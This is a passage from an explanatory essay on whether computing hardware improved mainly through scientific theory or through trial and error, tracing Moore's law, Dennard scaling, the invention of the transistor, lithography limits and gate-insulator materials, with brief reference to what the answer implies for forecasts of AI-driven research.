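# Did computing hardware improve through scientific understanding or through trial and error, and what does the answer imply for AI?

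## Computing hardware trends and the two explanations

For about eighty years, computing hardware has improved faster than almost any other technology. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that the real price of a standard calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850, when clerks did the work by hand, and 2006. One explanation is that engineers knew from physics and chemistry which changes to a device would work before they tried them. Another is that they tried many variants, kept the ones that worked, and learned the reason later or never. A third is that the pace came from money and coordination, wherever the ideas came from. There seems to be no standard account of the dispute. Parts of it appear in the history of technology, in innovation economics, and in forecasts of artificial intelligence, where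 forecasters use the hardware record to guess how fast AI research could go.

### Transistors, wafers, nodes and yield

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Enough transistors wired together can add, compare and store numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries both the transistors and their wiring. *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (Chris Mack, IEEE Spectrum, 2015) traces the design to Fairchild Semiconductor in California, where in 1959 Jean Hoerni built a transistor flat in the surface of the silicon and Robert Noyce showed how to cover such transistors with insulating oxide and connect them with aluminium on top. Fairchild's first silicon integrated circuit, announced in 1961, had four transistors.

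Manufacturers make many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. They build the chips in layers. For each layer, they deposit a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern of light onto the coating (lithography), and etch away the film wherever the pattern has left it bare. Other steps add impurities that change how the silicon conducts. After many rounds, they cut the wafer into chips and test them. Deposition and etching act on the whole wafer, so a larger wafer spreads their cost over more chips.

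Yield is the share of chips that work. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, and Mack puts yields at around 20 per cent in the 1970s and 80 to 90 per cent by 2015. Gordon Moore, Fairchild's research director, later recalled that only 10 to 20 per cent of the company's individual transistors worked. A small chip failed about as often as a single transistor, because flaws take up space and one flaw tends to ruin neighbouring transistors together. If failures had been independent, the chance of getting eight good transistors on one chip would have been about one in 400,000 at best.

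A process node is one generation of manufacturing technology, meaning a particular set of machines, materials and recipes. In the early 1990s chipmakers began to name nodes after the size of the features they could print. They still use names such as "7 nm" (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre), but these no longer match the size of any part of the transistor.

### The trends to be explained

Moore's law, the best-known trend, started as a claim about cost. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also makes a flaw more likely. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number, which was about 50 in 1965. Moore judged that this number had been doubling roughly every year and extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975. He had only five data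 points, from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the article. His extrapolation still came close. Mack reports that by 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components.

In the article, Moore saw no barrier comparable to the thermodynamic limits on chemical reactions that would prevent yields of 100 per cent, and he thought that raising yields required no fundamental research: "Only the engineering effort is needed." Physics could therefore rule out a fundamental barrier, but it did not identify which source of flaws to remove first.

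Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) separated the growth into its sources. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of roughly 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", by which he largely meant less wasted space between components. Because the newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, he allowed for only one more factor of four from cleverness and forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. (Many people, including Nordhaus, quote 18 months, but Moore wrote two years.) The forecast held for processors, even though Intel soon abandoned the type of memory chip on which Moore had based it. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives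 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip of 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 of 2000, a doubling about every two years. By 2015, Mack wrote, manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, and the trend had long since become an expectation that companies worked to meet.

Nordhaus's series extends further back than Moore's law, which counts components on chips and so starts in 1959. It measures how many times a machine could perform a standard set of calculations per second and per dollar, with hand calculation set to one. To cover the whole period, Nordhaus linked different measures, from addition speed for older machines to suites of test programs for newer ones. Until the 1940s, performance improved by around 3 per cent a year, probably no faster than the economy as a whole. As late as 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best local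 operator of an electric calculator in four out of five events at a contest in Tokyo.

The trend then changed in about 1944, according to a statistical test, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well. The cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37 per cent a year from 1945 to 1980, halving every 1.9 years, and at 64 per cent a year after that, halving every 1.1 years.

The steep fall began with relays and vacuum tubes. Physicists at Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and computers began to use it only in the mid-1950s, so neither the physics of silicon nor the working habits of chip factories can account for the fall's first decade. Either the whole trend has a more general explanation, or different periods have different explanations. The second possibility is more plausible than a straight line on a chart would suggest, because progress slowed in the 1960s and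 1970s for reasons that Nordhaus could not resolve. He also warned of large errors in the data before 1945, where estimates of a machine's performance differ by up to a factor of three. Errors of that size make the pre-war growth rate uncertain but could hardly have produced the break.

Energy use followed a similar course. A single operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on modern accelerators, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jonathan Koomey (2010), who studies the energy use of computers, found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009. For vacuum-tube machines alone, they doubled every 1.35 years, so this trend also began before silicon. He attributes it to smaller components. A smaller tube has less capacitance, so each switching operation moves less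 charge, and a smaller transistor moves fewer electrons over a shorter distance. Engineers seeking faster computers therefore made them more efficient too.

### Where the trends stand in 2025–26

Dennard scaling, the rules under which smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, ended around 2000. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey found that efficiency at peak output doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000.

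Cost per transistor held out longer. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives the following estimates, with the 12 nm node set to 1:

| Node | Wafer price | Area | Transistor cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.29 |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

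A transistor became 38 per cent cheaper from 12 nm to 7 nm, but only about 4 per cent cheaper from 5 nm to 3 nm. Its area shrank by more than a third in the latter step, but the wafer cost much more. These figures are rough, because wafer price times area does not quite give transistor cost, and other estimates are more pessimistic. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, which relies on the consultancy's own model, estimates that the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 at the 5 nm node of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to around $11 at its later A16 node. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, mentions an analysis in which cost per transistor has not fallen for over a decade. The $30,000 wafer price in that headline is itself from a press report, and PhoneArena relayed another report of $22,000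 to $24,000. On this evidence the steep decline in cost per transistor is over, but it is unclear whether the cost is now falling slowly or rising.

The price of AI computation is still falling fast. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rose about 49 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. In Nordhaus's logarithmic terms the increase is about 40 per cent a year, close to his rate for 1945–1980 and well below his rate after 1980. The comparison is loose because Epoch uses peak performance from specification sheets and its estimate covers only three years. Most of the gain came after the middle of 2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

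Chip design explains part of the gap between stagnant transistor costs and cheaper computation. Epoch AI's hardware database shows raw operations per second on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, growing by around 20 per cent a year. Further gains came from tensor cores, which are circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic in AI models, and from shorter number formats. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a chip from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up typical deep-learning work by at most 2.9 times, compared with eight times under the traditional reading of Moore's law. One reason is that much of the work is limited by memory traffic, which a newer manufacturing process does not by itself speed up. Buyers are also spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Compared with the 49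 per cent figure, this means that bigger budgets contribute at least as much as better chips.

### The two accounts

The scientific-understanding account holds that hardware improved mainly because people used theory to predict which changes would work before trying them. The trial-and-error account holds that it improved mainly because people built and tested variants whose results they could not predict from theory. K. Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, coined the phrase "exploratory engineering" for the theoretical analysis of systems that nobody can yet build, which has to rely on calculation alone because no trial is possible. The phrase could also fairly describe trial-and-error work, but that is close to the reverse of what Drexler meant.

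Chip engineers use physics every day, and manufacturers run test wafers through every new process before selling it. Both explanations allow for theory and for trial and error, but they disagree about which one limited the pace of improvement. Suppose the laboratories of 1970 had had either twice as many test wafers and the same physics, or the same number of wafers and the physics of 1990. The better physics would have sped up progress more if understanding was the limit, and the extra wafers would have done so if trial and error was. Nobody can run that experiment, so all the evidence is indirect. The answer may also differ between the factors that Moore separated in 1975, since larger chips depended on removing defects, finer lines depended on optics and chemistry, and the factor he called cleverness depended on circuit design.

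AI forecasters care which explanation is right because it affects how much a faster or smarter researcher could speed up progress. If understanding was the bottleneck, a machine that reasons a hundred times faster than a physicist might achieve decades of hardware progress in much less time. If trials were the bottleneck, the machine would still have to wait for the factory to make each wafer, and its advantage would shrink to choosing better trials and learning more from each. The same reasoning applies to AI research, where the expensive trial is a training run. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and futurist Ray Kurzweil were already arguing over a version of this question in 2011.

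### Four tests

The first test is whether anyone predicted the result before the trial. The prediction has to be specific. Theory gets little credit for predicting that smaller transistors will be better unless the prediction specifies how much better, and at what dimensions and voltage. An explanation developed after the device works gets no credit on this test, no matter how good the physics is.

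The second test is how many trials each improvement took. If theory led, a handful of experiments should have been enough, mostly to confirm and adjust. Hundreds of failures before a success suggest trial and error, especially if the design that worked was not an early favourite. A high count is not conclusive, though, because engineers also run many trials when each one takes little time or money, or when they are tuning a machine whose physics they understand well.

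The third test is whether the knowledge transferred to new materials and factories. An equation holds in any factory. If a process that ran well in one factory fails in another with the same machines, or if engineers have to start over with a new material, their knowledge was closer to a recipe.

The fourth test is whether theory foresaw the limits. People who know why a technology works should have some idea of where it will stop improving. Moore did fairly well on this in his 1975 paper. He saw that gains from clever design were running out and got the new rate of progress about right, although he argued from geometry, based on how much empty space remained on the chip, and needed no deep physics. A predicted limit that later proved false counts against the scientific-understanding account only if the forecaster derived it from physical law rather than from what the tools of the day could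 do.

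## The case that scientific theory drove hardware progress

### The physics behind the transistor

For decades, radio makers used crystals that conduct better in one direction than the other before anyone could explain why. The explanation came from quantum mechanics. In 1931 the British physicist Alan Wilson showed how the energies electrons can have in a crystal form bands, separated by gaps that no electron can occupy. A full band carries no net current. In a semiconductor such as silicon or germanium, only a small gap separates the highest full band from the empty one above it, so the crystal conducts a little when heat lifts some electrons across.

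The theory also explained why samples of the same crystal behaved so differently. An arsenic atom has five outer electrons and the bonds in germanium use only four, so each arsenic atom in a germanium crystal releases a mobile electron. A gallium atom has three, which leaves a hole, a missing electron that moves through the crystal like a positive charge. Deliberately adding such impurities, called doping, produces n-type material, with extra electrons, or p-type material, with extra holes. John Bardeen, one of the transistor's inventors, explained in his Nobel lecture, *Semiconductor research leading to the point contact transistor* (1956), that one antimony atom per ten million germanium atoms greatly changes the resistance. Experimenters who did not know this would have compared samples without noticing that their impurities differed.

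Theory also influenced the choice of material. Most experiments in the 1930s used copper oxide and selenium because companies sold devices made from them, but both have complicated structures and their conductivity is hard to control. After the war, Bell Labs chose germanium and silicon because experiments on them could be compared closely with theory. Bardeen said the aim was to understand semiconductors "not in empirical terms, but on the basis of atomic theory". Several laboratories had already learned to purify both elements during wartime work on radar detectors, so theory was only part of the reason for the choice.

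Bell Labs also had a particular device in mind, an amplifier based on the field effect. When a metal plate sits close to a thin slice of semiconductor, a voltage on the plate draws charge into the slice. If that charge can move, the slice conducts better, and a small signal on the plate can control a larger current. Inventors had already patented such amplifiers, apparently without getting them to work. In 1945 William Shockley, who co-led the solid-state research at Bell Labs, calculated that one was possible under existing semiconductor theory.

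### What the theory predicted in 1947 and what surprised the team

Shockley's device failed. In some tests, the predicted effect was more than a thousand times the smallest effect the instruments could detect, but they detected nothing. In March 1946 Bardeen proposed that electrons drawn to the surface got stuck there, in what he called surface states, and shielded the interior from the plate. Electrons also moved poorly through the team's thin films, which accounted for a factor of 50 to 100 in the discrepancy. Bardeen attributed the rest to the surface states.

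His theory explained several old puzzles, such as why the choice of metal hardly affected a rectifying contact. Shockley used it to predict that heavily doped n-type and p-type samples would differ in contact potential, a small voltage between touching materials. He and the experimenter Walter Brattain then found the difference in silicon. The theory also implied an electrical barrier just beneath the bare surface, and Brattain began shining light on samples to look for it.

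*Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) uses the laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what happened next. On 17 November 1947, following a suggestion from the chemist Robert Gibney, Brattain found that a conducting liquid on the surface overcame the shielding. Four days later, he and Bardeen had built an amplifier from a drop of liquid on silicon. The current changed in the direction they had predicted, but the device responded too slowly to be useful.

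The surprises began on 8 December, when Bardeen and Brattain switched to germanium. They measured a power gain of 330, but with a negative voltage on the liquid drop instead of the positive one they had expected. Bardeen suggested that the strong field had created a layer of holes at the surface. Brattain then tried to replace the liquid, which responded slowly, with a gold plate on an insulating oxide film, but he made a mistake in his procedure and the gold touched the germanium directly. On 15 December they found that the plate still controlled the current, but only when it was positive, again the reverse of what they expected. Bardeen concluded that holes were flowing from the gold through the germanium to a second contact nearby. He estimated that the device would amplify power if the contacts were about 0.005 cm apart. Brattain wrapped gold foil around a plastic wedge, slit the foil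 along the edge to make two contacts, and pressed it onto the germanium. The device worked in its first tests on 16 December.

Nobody had predicted the principle on which this transistor worked, and Bardeen said so in his lecture. Theory did help the team to interpret the surprise within about a day and to calculate what to build next. A group at Purdue University had seen a related effect months earlier. Ralph Bray, a graduate student there, noticed in early 1947 that the resistance around a metal point on germanium could fall far below its theoretical value. Holes were the cause, but the group did not realise this until it read Bell's paper. Bray (1997) later called the discovery an accident that favoured prepared minds. Purdue may not have been far behind, though. In January 1948 Bray's colleague Seymour Benzer suggested to Brattain that someone should put a second contact close to the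 first, which is nearly the layout of the transistor. (Brattain agreed that it would be a good experiment and walked away.)

The junction transistor is a better example of theory coming first. It also mattered far more commercially, since only one company seriously tried to make the 1947 device in quantity. Shockley designed it on paper on 23 January 1948, as a layer of p-type material between two n-type layers. A positive voltage on the middle layer would lower the barrier there, and the current of electrons across it would rise exponentially. For this to work, electrons had to survive the trip through a layer full of holes. On 18 February John Shive, who knew nothing of the design, reported an experiment in which holes had crossed a thin piece of n-type germanium, which is the same process with electrons and holes swapped. A practical version still wasn't built until April 1950. It needed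 single crystals, in which the carriers last 20 to 100 times longer, and Shockley had ignored a colleague's advice to use them.

Around 1960, Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng at Bell Labs also built a working field-effect transistor, using a layer of oxide grown on silicon to reduce the effect of surface states. Its descendants, called MOSFETs, make up nearly all modern chips. Shockley's calculation had therefore identified a workable approach about fifteen years before anyone could make the device.

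### Dennard scaling

By 1970 engineers wanted to know what would happen to a MOSFET if they made it smaller. IBM managers wanted chip memory at about a thousandth of the then-current cost per bit. Critchlow, who headed the department involved, recalls in his memoir *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that this required transistors about one-fifth the size. He and his colleague Robert Dennard decided to shrink a transistor they already understood and keep the electric fields inside it constant. A few days later Dennard and Fritz Gaensslen had derived the consequences. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a technical report on scaling from 1962, so they were not the first to think about it.

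The derivation needs only school physics. Every length in the transistor, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate (the controlling terminal), is divided by a factor k, and so is every voltage. Doping must rise by a factor of k so that the electrically depleted regions in the silicon shrink by the same factor.

Dividing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, k, leaves the electric field unchanged, because the field is voltage divided by distance. The insulator is therefore under no extra stress, and electrons travel at the same speed as before. The transistor's area is length times width, so it falls by a factor of k², and k² times as many transistors fit on a chip of the same size.

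Delay is the time a transistor needs to charge the next one. Capacitance, the charge stored per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by a factor of k. Voltage also falls by k, so the charge needed falls by k². The current falls only by k, because the transistor is narrower but the charge under each square micrometre of gate moves at the same speed and is the same size as before. Delay is charge divided by current, so it falls by k.

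Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses 1/k² as much power. The same area holds k² times as many transistors, so power per area stays the same. The table compares this with a shrink at fixed voltage, in the idealised case.

| Quantity | Voltage scaled | At k = 1.4 | Voltage fixed | At k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | k² | 1.96 | k² | 1.96 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 | 1/k² | 0.51 |
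| Energy per switching | 1/k³ | 0.36 | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 | k | 1.40 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1.00 | k³ | 2.74 |

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical scaling factor for one generation, so each generation could have twice as many transistors, running 40 per cent faster, for the same total power. Without something like this scaling, extra transistors would eventually have overheated the chip. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) therefore calls Dennard's scaling rules necessary, but not sufficient, for Moore's law.

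In IBM's test of the scaling laws, theory proved a better guide than many engineers' practical experience. The team started from a transistor with a 5-micrometre channel, a 20-volt supply and a 100-nanometre insulator, and built one with a 1-micrometre channel, a 4-volt supply and a 20-nanometre insulator. This fivefold reduction was equivalent to nearly five generations at k = 1.4. According to Critchlow, the measurements followed the scaling laws very closely. When Dennard presented the work in 1972, the audience laughed at the 20-nanometre insulator, because many engineers thought 100 nanometres was close to the practical limit.

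However, the industry only partly followed the rules. Customers had systems built around 5-volt chips, so manufacturers kept shrinking transistors at 5 volts from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s. This worked for a while because many early chips could have tolerated higher fields than 5 volts produced, and because better materials and designs later raised the tolerable field. Power and reliability problems finally pushed manufacturers to lower the voltage around 1990, as the right-hand side of the table would suggest. Even then, voltage fell by only about 15 per cent per generation, according to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), when the rules required 30. If clock speeds still rose by 40 per cent, power per unit area would have risen by roughly half each generation.

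Better transistors accounted for only part of the gain in speed. Critchlow estimated that clock frequencies rose about 3,000-fold in 25 years, while the basic performance of the transistor improved about 100-fold. The remaining factor of 30 came from better circuits, chip architecture and design methods. By these estimates, the transistor contributed a little over half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

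### Why leakage ended it

A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through. The gate sets up an energy barrier, and a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to get over it. *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* (2007) gives the standard formula, in which the leakage current is proportional to

exp(−V_T / (n k_B T/q)).

Here V_T is the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on; k_B is Boltzmann's constant (unrelated to the scaling factor k); T is the temperature; q is the charge of an electron; and n is a number that depends on the design and is at least 1. At room temperature k_B T/q is about 26 millivolts, whatever the size of the transistor. So each time the threshold voltage is lowered by 60 millivolts, the leakage is multiplied by ten if n is 1, and by less if n is larger.

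Dennard's rules reduce the threshold along with all the other voltages. At k = 1.4, one generation lowers a threshold of 0.40 volts to 0.29 and multiplies the leakage by up to about 80. Similar steps had done no harm when thresholds were high, because the leakage was tiny. Eventually leakage became a significant part of the chip's power consumption, and designers had to stop lowering the threshold. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold for the transistor to switch quickly, so it levelled off too. Meanwhile, the gate insulator had become only a few atoms thick, and electrons could tunnel through it.

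Sources date the end differently, partly because it was gradual. *Field-Effect Transistors based on 2-D Materials* (2023) puts it in 2003, at the 130 nm node, and *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) puts it about a year later. From then on, smaller transistors no longer brought much higher clock speeds. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip and left parts of the chip idle at any moment to keep it cool.

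This is good evidence for the scientific-understanding account, because the physics that explains the success also explains the failure. The exponential in the leakage formula is the same one Bardeen used in 1956 to calculate how many electrons in a semiconductor have enough energy to conduct. The 1974 paper on the scaling rules already described the behaviour of the threshold as a basic limitation. According to a forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi discussed leakage and tunnelling in a 1995 paper and concluded that both would remain fairly manageable until 2004, which is close to what happened. It was less certain how well engineers would work around the limit, and in 1999 Critchlow would not guess when silicon's limitations would start to dominate.

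### The resolution formula in lithography

Dennard's rules applied only if manufacturers could print smaller features, and optics set the terms for that. Light passing through a fine pattern spreads out, and it spreads more when the pattern is finer. A lens that misses too much of the spread light cannot reproduce the pattern. Engineers write the smallest printable half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) as

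half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA.

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The coefficient k1 covers everything else, such as the mask, the illumination and the light-sensitive coating. In a single exposure, k1 cannot go below 0.25. A pattern of regular lines splits the light into beams, and the lens has to collect at least two of them to form an image. When k1 is 0.25, those two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens.

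The last generation of deep-ultraviolet machines uses light of 193 nm. The numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air, but manufacturers reached 1.35 by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The limit is then 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet machines use light of 13.5 nm with an aperture of 0.33, which gives 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 10 nm. Newer ones with an aperture of 0.55 have a limit of about 6 nm. Patterns printed in production are somewhat larger than these limits, although chipmakers can print finer ones by exposing the same layer more than once.

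Engineers could therefore see decades ahead that they had three ways to improve, and they used all three. The first commercial steppers, machines of the late 1970s that exposed a wafer one small area at a time, used 436 nm light with an aperture of about 0.28 and a k1 of about 0.8, which gives lines a little over a micrometre wide. By the time of 193 nm immersion machines, the wavelength had fallen by a factor of 2.3, the aperture had grown nearly fivefold, and k1 had fallen by nearly a factor of three. A companion formula helped engineers choose between these options. Shortening the wavelength reduces the depth over which the image stays sharp in direct proportion, but enlarging the aperture reduces it with the square of the aperture, so a bigger lens would soon require an impossibly flat wafer. That is a strong reason to look for shorter wavelengths. Researchers in Japan were already projecting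 images with soft X-rays in the mid-1980s, though after many delays it took more than thirty years for extreme-ultraviolet machines to reach mass production.

The same formula also made 157 nm light a sensible next step after 193 nm. The industry spent years developing it and then gave up, partly because of problems with the calcium fluoride needed for the lenses.

### Giant magnetoresistance

Fundamental research can also reach products quickly. In 1988 Albert Fert in France and Peter Grünberg in Germany independently found that the electrical resistance of very thin layers of iron and chromium changes sharply in a magnetic field. Electrons have a property called spin, and a magnetic metal scatters electrons with one spin direction more than those with the other. If neighbouring iron layers are magnetised in the same direction, half the electrons pass through easily, but if they are magnetised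 in opposite directions, every electron meets a layer that scatters it strongly, and the resistance rises.

Giant magnetoresistance, discovered in 1988, is a large change in the electrical resistance of thin magnetic and nonmagnetic metal layers when a magnetic field is applied. Physicists had known since the 1930s that electrons of the two spin directions could carry current more or less separately, but the size of the effect surprised them. It was useful for disk drives, which read data by sensing tiny magnetic fields, because a more sensitive detector allows smaller bits. Stuart Parkin's group at IBM made and tested a very large number of layer combinations to find ones that worked at room temperature in weak fields and that a factory could make cheaply. By 1997, IBM was selling drives with read heads based on the effect. The case is good evidence that physics can lead to a new line of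 products within a decade, but weaker evidence that it can replace testing.

### Direction without a recipe

The main objection to the scientific-understanding account is that theory showed what to build but not how to build it. Dennard's rules called for a 20-nanometre insulator but didn't explain how to grow one. When the IBM team tried to make a whole memory chip at the new dimensions, the available etching methods could make single transistors but not the tightly packed patterns of a memory, so Hwa Yu's group had to develop a new etching process. Other specialists had to learn to grow thin oxides and to cope with the many small defects that finer printing exposed. In *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, Friedman and Hanbicki (2021) similarly consider the factor Moore called cleverness nebulous but paramount in keeping the industry on its trend. If most of the time and money went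 into such work, theory was not what limited the pace.

The usual reply is that without theory to guide them, engineers would have had too many designs to try. Suppose a transistor has six adjustable quantities, such as channel length, insulator thickness, doping and supply voltage, and engineers consider ten values for each. That makes a million possible designs, each of which takes weeks to make in a factory. Dennard's rules reduce the choice to a single number, k.

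This reply overlooks that nobody searches a million designs at random. Engineers start from a transistor that works, change something, and keep the change if it helps. But the theory also shows how this method could fail. The benefits of scaling come from changing everything together, so someone testing one change at a time could have rejected every change that scaling requires. If engineers shorten only the channel, the gate starts to lose control of the current. If they thin only the insulator, the field across it rises and it may break down. If they lower only the voltage, the circuit becomes slower, as some manufacturers found when they first moved to 5 volts.

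The long period at 5 volts limits this argument. For about fifteen years, manufacturers shrank transistors without lowering the voltage, although the scaling rules called for reducing both. Chips still got faster and denser because people kept improving the oxides and the shape of the transistor. Manufacturers could therefore make progress in the short run without following the rules, but the resulting heat eventually brought the industry back to them.

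## The case that trial and error drove hardware progress

The strongest form of the trial-and-error account is that engineers mostly learned how to make transistors by trying things, and found out afterwards why those things had worked. Someone can believe this and still accept the physics of transistors. Dennard's scaling rules, for example, assume that a MOSFET already has a thin, reliable insulator between its gate and the silicon. Bell Labs discovered that insulator by accident in 1955, and nobody could make it reliable until the mid-1960s.

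### The protective oxide

In the early 1950s chemists expected silicon to burn like coal if heated in air, because it sits directly below carbon in the periodic table. Researchers at Bell Labs doped silicon by heating it in the vapour of an impurity, whose atoms slowly diffused into it. They sealed each wafer in a quartz capsule to keep air out. Carl Frosch, a chemist, wanted a method better suited to factories, so he and his technician Lincoln Derick passed the impurities over the wafers in a stream of hydrogen. This often pitted the silicon, and at around 1,100 °C it could destroy a wafer.

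According to the Computer History Museum's *1955*, the hydrogen briefly caught fire and put water vapour into the furnace. The wafers came out covered in a glassy layer of silicon dioxide and were no longer pitted. In *Silicon Burns*, Clark, who was developing transistors at Bell Labs at the time, instead blames leaky rubber tubing that let in air after Frosch moved to a new laboratory. In both accounts, the gas that made the oxide got into the furnace by mistake.

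Frosch guessed the cause while driving home, according to Clark, and the next day he produced the layer on purpose by heating silicon in air. When a puzzled colleague heated a piece of silicon left over from wartime radar work, it came out looking like moss. That silicon consisted of many small crystals, and the old belief was true of it. On a pure single crystal, the oxide sealed and protected the surface. Chemists knew that silicon reacts with oxygen but had not realized that the reaction could be useful. A year later, a chemist at another company was still warning Clark not to try it.

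Frosch and Derick spent the following months testing which impurities the oxide blocked and which passed through it, as gallium did. By etching holes in the oxide, they could dope only the silicon under the holes. Hoerni's flat transistor and the integrated circuit both depended on this technique.

### Sodium in the first MOS transistors

The oxide also served as the gate insulator in the first MOSFETs, which for several years were too unstable to sell. The voltage needed to switch one on drifted with time and temperature. Deal, who worked on the problem at Fairchild, recalls drifts of 50 volts or more at 200 °C or below in *A Scientist’s Perspective on the Early Days of MOS Technology*. He lists at least six causes that researchers proposed, including missing oxygen atoms, protons, and charge caught in slow traps.

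In October 1963 his colleague Ed Snow began testing whether the choice of gate metal affected stability. Fairchild normally evaporated aluminium onto the oxide from a hot tungsten filament. Platinum and tantalum have much higher melting points, so Snow had to evaporate them with an electron beam. Both gave more stable devices. He then used the beam on aluminium, and that was stable too, so the metal was not the cause. Next he deliberately contaminated devices with sodium, lithium, magnesium and calcium, and sodium caused the most drift. Researchers later found that the makers of the tungsten wire had drawn it through a die lubricated with sodium, which evaporated along with the aluminium.

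Sodium forms positive ions that move through the oxide when there is a voltage on the gate, and their charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches. The physics is simple once somebody knows that the sodium is there, but Fairchild could not have learned from transistor theory what lubricant its wire supplier used.

Knowing what made MOSFETs unstable did not solve the problem everywhere. Fairchild's researchers published more than two dozen papers on the oxide between 1964 and 1967, yet the company could not consistently make stable MOSFETs in its own development groups or at its factory in the next town. This counts against the scientific-understanding account on the test of whether knowledge transferred between factories.

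Deal and Andrew Grove, later the head of Intel, did produce a successful theory of how the oxide grows:

x² + Ax = B(t + τ).

Here x is the oxide thickness, t is the time in the furnace, A and B are constants for a given temperature and gas, and τ corrects for any oxide present at the start. When the layer is thin, x² is negligible and the thickness increases in proportion to time, because the reaction at the silicon surface limits the growth rate. When the layer is thick, Ax is negligible and the thickness increases with the square root of time, because oxygen has to diffuse through the existing oxide to reach the silicon.

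Engineers could use the equation to grow layers between 20 and 200 nanometres thick. Deal wrote in 2007 that a different mechanism, which nobody fully understands, takes over below 20 nanometres, so engineers generally have to rely on measurements. IBM's test of the scaling rules used a 20-nanometre insulator. *The High-k Solution*, by the Intel engineers Bohr, Chau and colleagues (2007), reports that Intel's was 1.2 nanometres thick by 2003. Manufacturers had therefore thinned the insulator, the most delicate layer in the transistor, nearly 17-fold without a complete theory of how it grew.

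### The search for a new gate insulator

An insulator 1.2 nanometres thick is about five atoms deep, and electrons tunnelled through it. Intel needed a layer thick enough to stop them that still let the gate control the current. That control depends on capacitance, which is proportional to k divided by thickness, where k measures how strongly a material responds to an electric field. For silicon dioxide, k is about 4. Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* (2008) cites an estimate that the eventual replacement had a k six to eight times higher. In principle, 7 to 10 nanometres of such a material could have the same capacitance as 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide.

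Intel's search began around 1996. The team studied aluminium oxide, titanium dioxide, tantalum pentoxide, lanthanum oxide, and the oxides and silicates of hafnium and zirconium. They made simple capacitors from these materials and repeatedly charged and discharged them. For two years everything they tried worked badly, because charge got stuck next to the gate and changed the device's behaviour from one cycle to the next.

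The problem was how the team made the layers. Both of their deposition methods left tiny gaps and pockets where charge could collect. They switched to atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with the surface until it has formed a single layer of atoms and then stops. Hafnium and zirconium compounds deposited this way were much more stable. For two years, the team had been getting bad results from materials that could work. When a trial failed, they couldn't tell from the result whether the material or the method was at fault.

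When Bohr and colleagues built complete transistors, the devices needed too much voltage to switch on and carried current slowly. The team concluded that it had to replace the silicon gate with metal, using a different metal for each of the two types of transistor on a chip. Few metals with suitable electrical properties could survive the high-temperature step that followed gate deposition, and the team hit many dead ends in its search. Much of the industry also tried turning the silicon gate into a nickel compound, but nearly everyone had given up on this by late 2006. Intel finally deposited the gate after the heating step, although many competitors thought this too big a departure from normal practice.

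So replacing one insulator required a new deposition method, two new metals and a new order of steps. Intel (2003) announced in November 2003 that it had identified the right materials, but did not start selling chips made with them until late 2007. Even some of the developers were surprised when the first full test chip, which had more than a billion transistors, worked in January 2006.

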